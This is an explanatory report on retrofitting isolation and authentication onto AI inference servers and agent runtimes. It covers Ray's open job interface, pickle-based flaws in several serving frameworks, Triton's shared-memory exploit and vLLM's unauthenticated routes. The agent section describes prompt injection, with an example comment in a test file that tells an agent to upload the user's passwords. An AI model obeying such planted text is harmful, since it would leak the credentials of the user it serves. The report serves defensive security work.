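# Adding isolation and access control to AI inference servers and agent frameworks after they are built

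## What did these systems assume, and what would isolation add?

An inference server, such as vLLM, SGLang, Triton or Ollama, loads a trained AI model and answers requests to run it. An agent runtime, one layer up, runs a language model in a loop, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as reading a file or running a command, and returns the results to the model. Developers wrote many programs of both kinds for one trusted user, or for a private network whose machines all belonged to one team. Companies now run some of these programs for customers who are strangers to each other, and let agents read web pages and emails that anyone can write.

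A retrofit adds a protection to software that is already in use and was designed without it. Here the protection is isolation, which keeps users, programs and data apart so that a fault or an attack in one place stays there. What a retrofit has to add depends on what the existing software shares.

### Terms

A process is a running program. The operating system gives each process its own range of memory, called its address space, and normally stops other processes from reading or changing it. This is called process isolation. NIST, the US standards agency, also says that processes should communicate through controlled channels, as quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-39 Mappings*. Two processes can also ask for a region of shared memory that both can use directly, which avoids copying data but removes some of the isolation between them.

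A trust boundary is a place in a system where software must check incoming requests or data before acting on them. Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. According to IEEE's *Authorization*, a user who has proved their identity may still be refused. A sandbox enforces limits on the files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. A tenant is a customer or user who shares a system with others and must not see their data.

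### One request through an inference server

According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, a typical set-up on a machine with four graphics processors (GPUs) has six processes: one API server, one engine core and four GPU workers.

The API server receives the message over HTTP and turns the text into tokens, the integers that stand for fragments of words. The same process also loads any image the message links to. The operator can require an API key at this step, although vLLM's *Security* page lists several paths on the same server that the key does not cover. The server then passes on a list of tokens and some settings. The later steps don't use the sender's identity unless the operator has arranged otherwise.

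The engine core receives the tokens through a socket. It runs the scheduler, a loop that keeps choosing which requests to process next, and manages the KV cache. This cache stores the keys and values, which are numbers the model computes for each token and uses again when it processes later ones. Storing them saves the server from recomputing the whole conversation for each new token. With prefix caching, the server also reuses stored entries when a new request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one. OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends its growing conversation back to the model at every step, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that the computation needed to run the model grows linearly over the conversation with cache hits and quadratically without them. In basic prefix caching, the match depends only on the tokens, so the earlier request may have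 come from a different customer.

Each GPU worker then loads its part of the model, runs the computation and manages the memory of one GPU. To keep the hardware busy, the scheduler groups requests from many users into one batch, which the workers process together. A worker's address space and its GPU's memory therefore hold data from all those users. The operating system can isolate the worker process from other processes, but it can't isolate the users' data from each other within that process.

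The new tokens go back to the API server, which turns them into text and streams them to the user.

This path crosses several address spaces, but the reason vLLM's developers give for the split is to "separate concerns and maximize throughput", not security. The processes act on each other's messages because they all belong to one server. In a larger deployment, every API server connects to every engine core, and a server with eight GPUs can have up to 17 processes. An attacker who took over one API server, for example through a bug in image decoding, could not read a worker's memory directly, but would have an open connection to every engine core, and each engine core passes work to its workers.

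The layout is not peculiar to vLLM. mstar's *Architecture* describes an API server, a central "conductor" and one worker process per GPU.

### One task through an agent runtime

In the worked example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in auth.ts. The runtime assembles the context, everything the model will read: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new request. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run the test command. The runtime runs the command and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the context. On the next turn the model requests two files. On the third it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. The fourth reply contains only text, and the loop ends.

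The context is the first thing the parties share. The user's words, the test output and the contents of both files reach the model as one sequence. Codex attaches a role to each item, and Bolin explains that the role indicates how much weight the content should have, with "system" at the top and "assistant" at the bottom. The model may or may not follow this guidance, whereas the operating system enforces an address space on every memory access. If a comment in the test file told the agent to upload the user's passwords, the model would read the comment alongside the real request. This is prompt injection, in which text in the data a model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) say the basic failure between agents and their tools is treating tool output as trusted instruction.

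The tool call then runs with the permissions of whoever started the runtime, unless someone has set a limit. Fixing auth.ts takes two files and one command, but the process can usually open everything in the user's home directory, including saved logins. Permissions that a program has only because of who started it, and that nobody granted for the task, are called ambient authority. Most runtimes offer some check on tool calls. Anthropic's lets developers approve tools in advance, block them or require confirmation. These checks don't always cover every tool. The Codex sandbox, for example, applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user adds through MCP, a common protocol for connecting outside tools to agents, have to enforce their own limits.

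The last step is storage, where one user's task can reach another's. OpenClaw is an assistant that people use through messaging apps, and a central program called the gateway manages its conversations. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists persistence as the final stage of each run and describes plug-in hooks that run in the same process as the loop. According to its *Security trust model*, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can, by default, read and search every conversation on its gateway, including other users'. The maintainers do not consider this a vulnerability. They support one trust boundary per gateway and tell anyone with mutually hostile users to run separate gateways.

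### Four separations

"Isolation" can mean at least four different things in these systems, and a product that provides one may provide none of the others.

The most familiar protection keeps outsiders away from the server with firewalls and authentication. These stop a stranger from using the model or changing its settings, but they don't isolate two customers with valid keys from each other.

Isolating the server's processes from each other is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over the HTTP front end from also controlling the GPU workers and the model's weights. Separate address spaces help, but each process must also check the data it receives from the others.

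Tenants are harder to keep apart when they share a process. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), which describes the virtual machines behind Amazon's cloud functions, requires that one workload be unable to access or infer another's data. A shared KV cache may allow such inference even when no one can read anyone else's memory, because a reply that starts unusually fast may reveal that someone else recently sent the same opening text.

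An agent must also be isolated from its host machine and from the data of people it is not working for. Firewalls against incoming traffic are little help because the agent is already inside and fetches the hostile text itself. Jing and colleagues make finer distinctions, with five boundaries between the agent and its users, tools, execution, other agents and the wider environment. Their scheme suits the study of agents, but shared KV caches are outside its main focus.

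### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

Attempts to add these separations repeatedly use three kinds of sandbox, which differ mainly in which kernel they expose to the program inside. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls memory and hardware, and programs use its services through system calls.

A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, network and other processes, but their system calls go straight to the host's kernel, which all containers on the machine share. When Google Cloud introduced gVisor, it wrote that "Traditional Linux containers are not sandboxes". An operator can block some system calls, but Agache and colleagues cite a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 of them, so a strict filter tends to break ordinary software. A kernel bug reachable through any permitted call can still expose the host.

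gVisor places a second kernel between the program and the host. It is a reimplementation of Linux that runs as an ordinary process, answers the program's system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of calls to the host. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker would have to defeat both kernels to escape. System calls become slower, and a program cannot use any Linux feature that gVisor's developers have not rebuilt.

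A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that runs its own complete Linux kernel, which the host treats as untrusted. The processor's virtualisation features and a small monitor program separate that kernel from the host. Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker, Amazon's monitor, adds less than 5 MB of memory per microVM, starts application code in under 125 milliseconds, and has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in the older QEMU.

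It is fairly settled that a container provides weaker isolation than a microVM. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents, leaves open how microVMs compare with Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, because the answer depends on the attacker. Information can also leak regardless of how a sandbox isolates the kernel. gVisor sandboxes that start from the same container image may share the host's copy of its files, which *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) identifies as a source of timing leaks.

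GPUs further complicate isolation for inference servers. gVisor supports them by relaying driver operations to the host kernel's drivers, as gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* explains, so sandboxed programs can again reach part of the host kernel. Firecracker's developers removed the GPU driver from the code they started with. Both tools seem better suited to running an agent's commands than a GPU worker. None of the three separates two tenants whose data sit in the same process. For a similar reason, gVisor's documentation advises running different customers' workloads in different sandboxes, since an attacker who takes over a program inside a sandbox can still access everything that sandbox may reach.

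### Why the original choices were reasonable

One reason was speed. The scheduler and the workers exchange messages continuously while the model generates text, so checking each message adds work to the busiest part of the system. When vLLM's developers redesigned its core for version V1, they aimed for near-zero processor overhead, code that is easy to modify, and features that work with no configuration. Certificates, user accounts and per-tenant limits all need configuring, and a researcher who wants to try a model quickly has little use for them.

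Leaving out isolation and access control mattered little in the settings these systems assumed. A laptop with one user has no other tenants to protect. On a private network, the firewall was supposed to keep strangers out. vLLM's security page and the *Security* page of Ray, a framework for spreading work across many machines, still tell operators to provide such a network.

Agent developers had a further reason to leave access open, since agents need it to do their work. A coding agent has to open the user's files to fix the user's code, and one that asks before every command is tiresome to work with. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without approval prompts, which its maintainers say is intentional. This default makes some sense for the "single-user, personal-assistant model" described in an earlier version of its security guidance.

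However, having only one user is a weaker reason to omit isolation from agents than from inference servers. An inference server on a private laptop becomes risky when someone exposes it to a network or invites other users. An agent on the same laptop is at risk as soon as it reads a hostile email, because prompt injection requires neither a second user nor an open port. OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledge this risk by advising operators to assume that the model can be manipulated.

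### Three routes

An operator who wants more isolation than the original design provides can wrap the system, change its inside or replace it.

Wrapping puts a boundary around the existing program without changing it. The wrapper may be a proxy that authenticates callers, a microVM that holds an agent, or a separate copy of the server for each tenant. Amazon's Lambda service is an encouraging precedent. It used to separate each customer's functions from one another with containers, and later moved them to Firecracker microVMs. Customers' programs could be arbitrary Linux binaries, and Amazon required that they run without code changes or recompilation. But a wrapper can act only on what crosses it. If two tenants' requests go through the same proxy into the same KV cache, the proxy cannot separate them inside the cache.

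Developers can add controls in those places by changing the system's own code. They can make a server's processes authenticate each other, tag cache entries with their owner, or use privilege separation, which splits an agent so that only a small part holds the passwords and the rest must send it requests. These changes require someone who understands the code, and they must keep working through every later release and with every plug-in that relied on the earlier lack of restrictions.

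Replacement means moving to a system whose designers set its isolation boundaries from the start. This gives the most freedom in principle, though new versions tend to inherit old parts. vLLM V1 introduced a new scheduler, KV cache manager, worker and API server, but kept the earlier version's model implementations, GPU code and distributed control plane, which coordinates work across machines. Its developers did not list separating tenants among their design goals.

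## Can authentication be added to a serving cluster already in use?

Since 2025, the developers of Ray have been adding authentication to a system already in use. Ray runs Python programs on a cluster, a group of machines that work together, and includes a library for serving models. It used to run any program that arrived over the network without checking who had sent it. In November 2025 the developers added an authentication check, which operators had to turn on, and they are still extending it to all users. vLLM's developers have also been extending API key protection to more of their server.

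### Ray's open job interface

Developers submit programs to a Ray cluster through its Jobs API, which shares port 8265 with a web dashboard. In late 2023 Bishop Fox, Protect AI and Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray to Anyscale, the company that maintains it. One was that the Jobs API had no authorisation, so anyone who could reach the port could run code on the machines. Anyscale fixed the other four in version 2.8.1 but disputed this one, which is listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws.

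According to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, from March 2024, Anyscale gave two reasons for Ray's lack of authorisation. The company regarded the open interface as a feature, because Ray exists to run the code that people send it. It also accepted that Ray should eventually have authorisation, but said that adding it was complex and might break existing users' set-ups.

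Attackers were already using the interface. Oligo, which sells security monitoring, found hundreds of compromised clusters, most of them running cryptocurrency miners or giving attackers a remote command line. It also found exposed database passwords, private SSH keys and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and Stripe accounts. The report's title refers to thousands of servers, and each cluster contains many.

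*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign. The attackers first sent jobs that only contacted a free public call-back service, so they could see which clusters had run them. They then submitted a program that listed every machine in the cluster and used Ray's own scheduler to start malware on each one. They did not need a memory bug or a stolen password. One of the clusters had more than a thousand machines.

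The number of open clusters is less certain. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000 in one passage and over 200,000 in another. They describe a rise from a few thousand, but in a caption they call it a tenfold increase, which would imply a starting point nearer 20,000. Their published commands and logs are good evidence that attackers broke into real companies' clusters, but they confirmed only "a portion" of the exposed servers as vulnerable or compromised and give no total for compromised servers. Some of the exposed servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

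### One token for the whole cluster

Anyscale announced token authentication for Ray on 21 November 2025, three days after that report. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) describes a token that works as a shared password. The operator creates one token for the cluster and copies it to every machine in the cluster and every computer that sends work to the cluster. Ray's client software puts the token in the header of each request, and the component that receives the request drops it if the token differs from the one the cluster started with. Ray's components also send the token when they call each other, so the check covers internal control services as well as the dashboard and the Jobs API.

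Some traffic that stays on one machine is exempt from authentication. Ray programs exchange large pieces of data through Plasma, a shared-memory store that they reach through a Unix domain socket, a channel between processes on the same computer. Saglam leaves this traffic unchecked on the grounds that it takes place in a trusted context, which is true if everything on the machine belongs to the same team.

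The authentication check covers some of Ray's services more reliably than others, depending on how developers built them. According to *Token Authentication*, a design document for Ray's developers, all the C++ services that use gRPC, a common protocol for calls between programs, share one piece of request-handling code, so a single check there covers all of them, including any written later. Python services get the check if their developers use the project's helper functions. Developers have to add it by hand to each HTTP service. The retrofit was easiest where existing code already sent all its requests through one place.

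Ray sends the token over unencrypted HTTP, so anyone who can listen to the connection can copy it. Operators have to add encryption themselves, for example with an SSH tunnel or a proxy that handles TLS, the encryption used by secure websites.

### Why the token doesn't separate users or jobs

When two teams share a Ray cluster, they have the same token. If a request arrives to delete one team's job, Ray can check that the sender has the token but can't tell which team sent the request, and anyone who passes the check may do anything. Ray's *Security* page says that Ray doesn't try to isolate jobs from one another and has no access controls for developers who share a cluster. It recommends separate clusters for workloads that need isolation.

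The shared token never expires, so to withdraw one person's access, the operator has to stop the cluster, restart it with a new token and send that token to everyone else.

A Ray job can probably read the authentication token. By default, the token is stored in plaintext in the home directory of the user who runs Ray, and programs running as that user can normally open it. Ray's developers say in their guide for version 2.61 that, for local development, they assume a machine has only one tenant or that all its users trust each other. An attacker who gets malicious code into a legitimate job, perhaps through a package the job installs, is therefore already past the authentication check.

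Since Ray 2.55, operators who run Ray on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, have been able to use Kubernetes' own permissions to decide which users may access a cluster. This distinguishes users when they connect but adds no isolation between their jobs.

### Off by default, and a withdrawn CVE

Ray 2.52.0 introduced token authentication. The package index piwheels dates the release to 21 November 2025, while Anyscale later gave 26 November. Authentication was opt-in, although Saglam's announcement called it "an opt-out". Ray ran without it until the operator set the environment variable RAY_AUTH_MODE to "token".

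The security company VulnCheck objected to Ray leaving token authentication off by default. Its *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rated the default 9.3 out of 10 for severity, because a remote attacker with network access could still run code on a newly installed cluster. VulnCheck registered the problem as CVE-2025-34351 on 26 November, but the number had been withdrawn by 2 December. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the report "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". A later version of the entry adds that the number conflicts with CVE-2023-48022, which Anyscale disputes.

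Under this test, a product's lack of authentication on a public network does not count as a vulnerability if its maintainers state that it is safe only on a private one. Other databases did not follow this test. A copy of OSV's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) last modified in February 2026 still carried GitHub's advisory on the same default, rated critical. Whether an operator got a warning could depend on which database their scanning tool used.

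### Attacks through the developer's own browser

Version 2.52.0 also fixed a flaw that exposed a weakness in relying on the network. As Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, a web page open on a developer's laptop can make the browser send requests to Ray running on the same machine. Ray tried to block these by rejecting any request whose User-Agent header, which identifies the browser, began with "Mozilla". But in Firefox and Safari, a script on a page can change that header.

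The attacker also had to get past the browser's same-origin policy, which limits what a page from one site can do with another. Researchers did this with DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain name leads first to the attacker's server, which delivers the page, and then to the developer's own machine. The browser treats both as the same site. The attacker could then run commands on the developer's laptop if the developer opened the page or was shown a malicious advert.

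A token stops this because the script can neither read nor guess it. A firewall against incoming traffic doesn't, because the request to Ray starts on the laptop itself. The token was still optional on 17 August 2026, nearly nine months after the fix, when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with it, which The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* calls one of the tightest windows the agency issues.

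The new browser filter also had a gap, because it blocked only particular kinds of request and left one out. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), the dashboard in Ray versions up to 2.53.0 blocked POST and PUT requests from browsers, but not DELETE requests. If the dashboard was reachable, a malicious page could delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve, the model-serving library. OSV's *CVE-2026-27482* (2026) rates this 5.9, well below the earlier flaw's rating, since the attacker could interrupt work but not run code. Ray's developers closed the gap in version 2.54.0, in February 2026.

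### Turning the check on for everyone

Ray 2.59.0, released on 2 October 2026 according to pepy.tech's *ray*, turned on token authentication by default for local clusters. When a developer starts Ray from a Python script, Ray creates a token, saves it and writes one line to the log, so the developer will hardly notice the change.

According to the Ray developers' guide for this stage, head and worker nodes handled authentication differently in clusters started from the command line. The head node, which coordinates the other machines, turned authentication on if it found a token and otherwise started without it and gave a warning. Worker nodes never turned it on by themselves, so a worker could fail to join a head node on the same computer, even with the right token file in place, until the operator set RAY_AUTH_MODE by hand.

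Version 2.61 is to make authentication the default for every cluster, including those that span many machines. It was not out on 29 November 2026, when PyPI, the main index of Python packages, still listed 2.60.1 as the latest version. Its documentation already describes what operators will have to change:

- A head node will refuse to start without a token. The operator must create one first and copy it to every worker and client.
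- Monitoring tools that collect Ray's metrics will need the token, unless the operator exempts the metrics.
- An operator who wants no authentication must set this on every node and client. If the two ends differ, the connection fails.
- With authentication off, several Ray services will reject any request that carries an Authorization header. A proxy that adds one for its own purposes has to remove it before passing the request on.

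Ray is strict about this because, if it quietly fell back to working without a token, one badly configured machine could leave a cluster open without anybody noticing. The developers have made the change easier elsewhere. Ray's tool for launching clusters in the cloud distributes the token itself, and programs that already handle a failed connection will also catch the new authentication error.

Even so, other software had to be updated to work with the token. According to Ray's Kubernetes guide, KubeRay, which runs Ray on Kubernetes, can create and distribute the token automatically. KubeRay also gained a History Server, which lets people inspect clusters that have already shut down. Its developers built the two features independently, and the History Server did not pass on the header that the dashboard needed. Anyscale reports that the two could not work together until KubeRay 1.7. Anyscale's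 worry about breaking changes was reasonable, because much of the work was in the clients, proxies and monitoring tools that had always connected without a password.

### vLLM's API key covers some routes

vLLM's server checks its optional API key only on routes whose paths begin in certain ways. In the guide for version 0.18, vLLM's developers name one such prefix, /v1, which covers the routes modelled on OpenAI's interface. By version 0.26, vLLM's developers had added /v2 and /inference. Most other routes on the same port are open to anyone who can reach them.

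| Route | Purpose | Version 0.18 | Version 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| /v1/chat/completions | Chat with the model | Key required | Key required |
| /inference/v1/generate | Generate text | Open | Key required |
| /invocations | Same inference functions as the /v1 routes | Open | Open |
| /pause | Stop generation for everyone | Open | Open |
| /update_weights | Change the model's weights | Not listed | Open |
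| Separate gRPC port | Generate text over another protocol | Not listed | Open if enabled |

vLLM's API key offers limited protection because the /invocations route doesn't require it. A caller without a key can use that route to access the same inference functions as a caller with one. Amazon SageMaker expects a route at that path, so removing it could inconvenience people who deploy vLLM on SageMaker.

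Authentication covered more routes in the later version, but the list of open routes also grew. The earlier guide lists three open routes for controlling the server's operation and the later one lists nine, although some of the six additions may have existed before they were documented. The most serious addition is /update_weights. Training programs use it during reinforcement learning to repeatedly send improved weights to a running server. Anyone else who can reach the route may be able to change how the model behaves for all its users. The gRPC port has no authentication or encryption, though vLLM opens it only when an operator asks for it.

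This design is likely to lead to new unauthenticated routes, because any route a developer adds outside the protected prefixes is open by default. If an operator loads a plug-in that adds its own routes, those are also open unless they fall under a protected prefix or the plug-in's author has written a separate check.

vLLM's developers tell operators not to rely on the key alone. They recommend a reverse proxy, a server that stands in front of vLLM and forwards only the routes on an approved list. Any route that the operator has not considered then stays closed. This is a wrapper, and it suits the problem well, since the operator needs only to decide which requests get in. The gRPC port needs its own protection, such as a firewall rule.

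GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) describes a flaw in every vLLM version from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 that let callers use even the protected OpenAI-style routes without the key. The security firm X41 found it while auditing source code. vLLM's key check runs inside Starlette, a library for building web services, which relies on the web server beneath it to interpret each request correctly. GitLab classes the flaw as an inconsistent interpretation of HTTP requests, which means that two layers can read the same request differently, and a check based on one reading can approve a request that the next layer handles as something else. A proxy with its own authentication would have given operators of those versions a second check, provided it did not misread the request in the same way.

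### Should the network be the boundary?

Ray's maintainers have good reason to keep asking for a private network. Ray has to run arbitrary code for its legitimate users, and checking a token does not distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones. The maintainers present the token as an addition to the network boundary, not a replacement for it. The case for vLLM is similar, because its machines exchange unprotected messages on other ports that the API key does not protect. An operator who added a key and then removed the firewall would be worse off.

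Critics reply that many operators never build the private network. Oligo's researchers spoke to industry experts who had not heard of the Jobs API, and found widely shared deployment templates that could expose the dashboard to the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz add that when a flaw is labeled "disputed", some scanning tools ignore it and there is no fixed version to install. *PYSEC-2026-520* (2026), OSV's advisory on the browser attack, blames Ray's "longstanding decision" not to authenticate critical interfaces.

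The maintainers are right that a private network is necessary, but the evidence suggests it is not enough. Operators exposed clusters by mistake, and the browser attack reached developers who had kept Ray on their own laptops. Anyscale now largely agrees. In August 2026 Saglam called isolation and authentication complementary, and the default planned for 2.61 gives the critics most of what they wanted. The two sides still disagree about whether to call the old behaviour a "vulnerability", which matters mainly because scanners and patching rules depend on that label.

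A secure default helps only people who upgrade. In pepy.tech's figures from soon after the release of Ray 2.59.0, the eight most downloaded versions made up just over half of the quarter's downloads. All eight were older than 2.59, and in all of them token authentication is off until somebody turns it on. These figures don't show how many running clusters are unprotected, because the new version had had little time to spread and some of the downloads came from automated test systems.

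## Can the processes inside a serving stack be made to distrust one another?

A private network keeps outsiders out of a serving cluster, but it does not help once an attacker has taken over a process inside it. Separate address spaces do little to contain the attacker if the other processes act on any message they receive. In several widely used inference servers, a message could contain a program that the receiving process would run.

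### Messages that can contain programs

Python's built-in pickle format turns almost any Python object into a string of bytes, which another process can turn back into the object. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, a pickle holds both the object's data and instructions for rebuilding it, which Python carries out as it reads the pickle. An instruction can call a function, including one that runs a shell command. Whoever writes the pickle can therefore run commands on the machine that reads it, and inspecting the object afterwards doesn't prevent this because the commands have already run.

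This does little harm when a program reads only the pickles it wrote itself. But inference servers sent pickles through ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between processes and machines. The recv_pyobj() function in ZeroMQ's Python version receives a message and unpickles it in one step. ZeroMQ can authenticate both ends of a connection with a mechanism called CURVE, but developers have to turn it on, and they had not done so in these servers.

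### ShadowMQ

In 2024, Oligo Security noticed the combination in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models. Its researchers then searched other projects, found nearly the same code in five more, and called the pattern ShadowMQ.

| Project | Response, according to Oligo | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | Replaced pickle with a JSON-based format | October 2024 |
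| vLLM | Relied on its new default engine | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | Added an HMAC check to messages | May 2025 |
| Max Server (Modular) | Replaced pickle with msgpack | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes | Still open when Oligo published |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | Still open when Oligo published |

Copying is part of the explanation. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Oligo says Modular's developers borrowed from both projects. Developers who copied the file got a fast message channel, along with vLLM's assumption that only its own machines could reach it. Oligo doesn't trace Llama Stack's or TensorRT-LLM's code to another project. Their developers may have written it independently, since recv_pyobj() is the easiest way to receive a Python object.

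Meta and Modular removed the cause by switching to JSON and msgpack, whose messages contain only data. NVIDIA instead used HMAC, in which the sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver drops the message if its own calculation gives a different result. This stops anyone without the key, but an attacker who has taken over a process that holds the key can still produce valid messages.

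The number of systems at risk is unclear. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet and says some clearly belonged to production inference servers, but ZeroMQ has many other uses. The company demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but reported none by criminals. The TensorRT-LLM vulnerability record in GCVE (2025) describes an attacker with local access to the server, a narrower danger than a port open to the internet.

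The same mistake came back in SGLang. In March 2026 CERT/CC published two more flaws that let an unauthenticated attacker run code by sending a pickle over the network. The first was in the module for generating images and other media, and the second was in a feature that runs the model's encoder separately. A researcher at Orca Security, which had been auditing several serving frameworks, found both. *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists only versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as affected by the first flaw, so that flaw probably came from new code rather than the file copied from vLLM. SGLang's developers fixed both in version 0.5.10. Fixing copied files is evidently not enough while developers still find pickle convenient for new features.

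### The repair that vLLM's maintainers declined to make

vLLM's case, CVE-2025-30165, concerns models too large for one machine. The lead machine publishes instructions on a ZeroMQ socket, and the other machines connect to it and unpickle whatever they receive. Because they start the connection themselves, an attacker can't just send them a message. The attacker has to take over the lead machine, or redirect the others to a fake one by corrupting the address tables on the local network.

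In their advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), the maintainers called the fix "fairly invasive" and decided not to make it. The flaw affected only V0, their older engine, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and only deployments that split a model across machines in a way they thought uncommon. They told anyone still using it to keep the machines on a secure network. OSV lists 0.10.0 as the first version without the flaw. In its timeline, Oligo describes the newer engine, V1, as the fix, but V1 was already the default when the maintainers disclosed the flaw in May 2025, and nobody repaired V0.

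The maintainers reasonably chose not to spend time reworking an engine that was being phased out. However, their advice to secure the network addresses only one of the two attacks they describe. A secure network makes it hard to redirect traffic, but an attacker who already controls the lead machine can still run code on all the others.

The maintainers did repair a smaller fault in the same channel, in version 0.8.5. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), the lead machine's socket accepted connections on every network interface, so anyone who could reach it could receive the internal messages, or slow the server down by opening many connections and leaving the messages unread. The maintainers considered the messages useless to an attacker.

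The vulnerable code outlasted the old engine because it belongs to MessageQueue, a component that V1 also uses. In vLLM 0.10.1, V1's standard program for managing workers created this queue only for workers on the same machine, so the queue's pickles did not cross the network. Developers later extended the program to several machines. In vLLM's source code from 2026, the program passes the lead machine's network address to MessageQueue, which unpickles what arrives from other machines without authenticating the sender. A comment a few lines above the new code still reads "does not support multi-node setting". A scanner that checks only for CVE-2025-30165 would not flag this version, because the CVE's listed range of affected versions ends at 0.10.0.

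jianzs (2026), in *[Bugfix] Fix message queue initialization order for cross-node DP*, proposed a small repair to the multi-machine mode, and Google's automated reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, warned that an attacker on the network could read prompts and run code on the workers. It recommended CURVE and a safer format. A maintainer pointed out that the proposal duplicated another one, and jianzs closed it the next day. Neither of them discussed the warning there. The warning probably overstated how easily an attacker could run code, since they would still have to take over or impersonate a machine that publishes messages. However, the lead machine unpickles the workers' replies, so an attacker who controls one worker could attack the lead machine too.

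### A private memory region with a public name

NVIDIA's Triton had a similar weakness in shared memory. Triton runs models through "backends", one for each framework. Its Python backend has a C++ component and a separate process that runs the model's code, and the two exchange data through a named region of shared memory. Any program that knows the name and has permission can open the region.

*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the security company Wiz, describes a way to use that name from outside. The attacker first sends a request so large that the backend runs out of shared memory. The resulting error message includes the region's full name, which ends in a long random identifier and would otherwise be very hard to guess.

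The attacker then used Triton's ordinary shared-memory feature. Instead of sending large inputs over the network, a client on the same machine can put them in its own shared memory and register the region's name with Triton. Triton didn't check whether the region belonged to the client, so an attacker could register the backend's private region and name it as the input or output of normal requests. This gave the attacker read and write access to the backend's internal data, including pointers and a queue of internal messages. Wiz says corrupting them could lead to control of the whole server, but it withheld the details of that step.

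Triton opened the region for a remote attacker who had no permission to open it. Security researchers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them. The operating system's process isolation worked as intended but did not prevent this, because Triton itself had permission to open the region.

Wiz reported the flaws in May 2025. On 4 August NVIDIA released version 25.07 of both the server and the Python backend, although Wiz doesn't describe how the new code differs. Another flaw involving the backend's shared memory region followed six weeks later. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025), an attacker could corrupt memory by "identifying and accessing" that region, which might crash the server. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23329* (2025) lists every version before 25.08 as affected, so version 25.07 had not fixed this flaw. Neither record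 explains how the attacker finds the region, and the attack may need an account on the machine. The later flaw does suggest that version 25.07 blocked one way of reaching the region but left others open.

### What PyTorch leaves out

Even if a server's developers secured all their own sockets, the libraries it is built on could open unprotected ones. Many inference servers are built on PyTorch, a machine-learning library whose torch.distributed package moves data between processes, GPUs and machines. According to PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, this package is "intended for internal communication only". *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, a revision of that policy, gives performance as the reason the package has no authorisation protocol or encryption. The package accepts connections from anywhere and runs the work it receives.

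PyTorch's developers don't treat any of this as a vulnerability. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* describes a flaw in which PyTorch unpickles data from the network, but notes that several parties dispute it because distributed computing in PyTorch is meant to work this way. XGBoost's *Security disclosure* likewise warns that the workers in XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, don't authenticate each other. This trust between processes suits a training job that has a group of machines to itself, but is a poor fit for a server that takes requests from the public.

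vLLM uses torch.distributed even on a single machine. One of its parts, TCPStore, is a small service through which processes find each other at start-up, and by default it listens on every network interface. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) shows how this defeated a precaution by vLLM's developers. They had given operators a setting to keep KV cache transfers on a private network address. PyTorch used that address only for outgoing connections and went on listening everywhere, so an attacker outside the private network could send the server a pickle. Three parties reported the problem independently. PyTorch's developers replied that the behaviour was intentional, and vLLM's developers worked around it in version 0.8.5 by forcing TCPStore to listen only on the chosen address. Fewer machines can now reach the service, but those that can still don't have to prove who they are.

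The same release fixed a similar flaw in vLLM's connection to Mooncake, a separate system for moving KV caches between machines. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, that connection also read pickles from ZeroMQ sockets open on every network interface.

### What each repair costs

**Data-only formats** stop a message from containing code. In vLLM V1, the API server and engine core exchange msgpack. The decoder rejects pickles unless the operator sets VLLM_ALLOW_INSECURE_SERIALIZATION, but MessageQueue ignores that option. The main drawback is compatibility, because developers have to write code for each kind of object they want to send, and some things that pickle can carry have no equivalent. For instance, vLLM lets a caller send its workers a Python function to run, which a data-only format can't carry. Any extension that depends on this has to change, or the operator has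 to turn on the insecure option.

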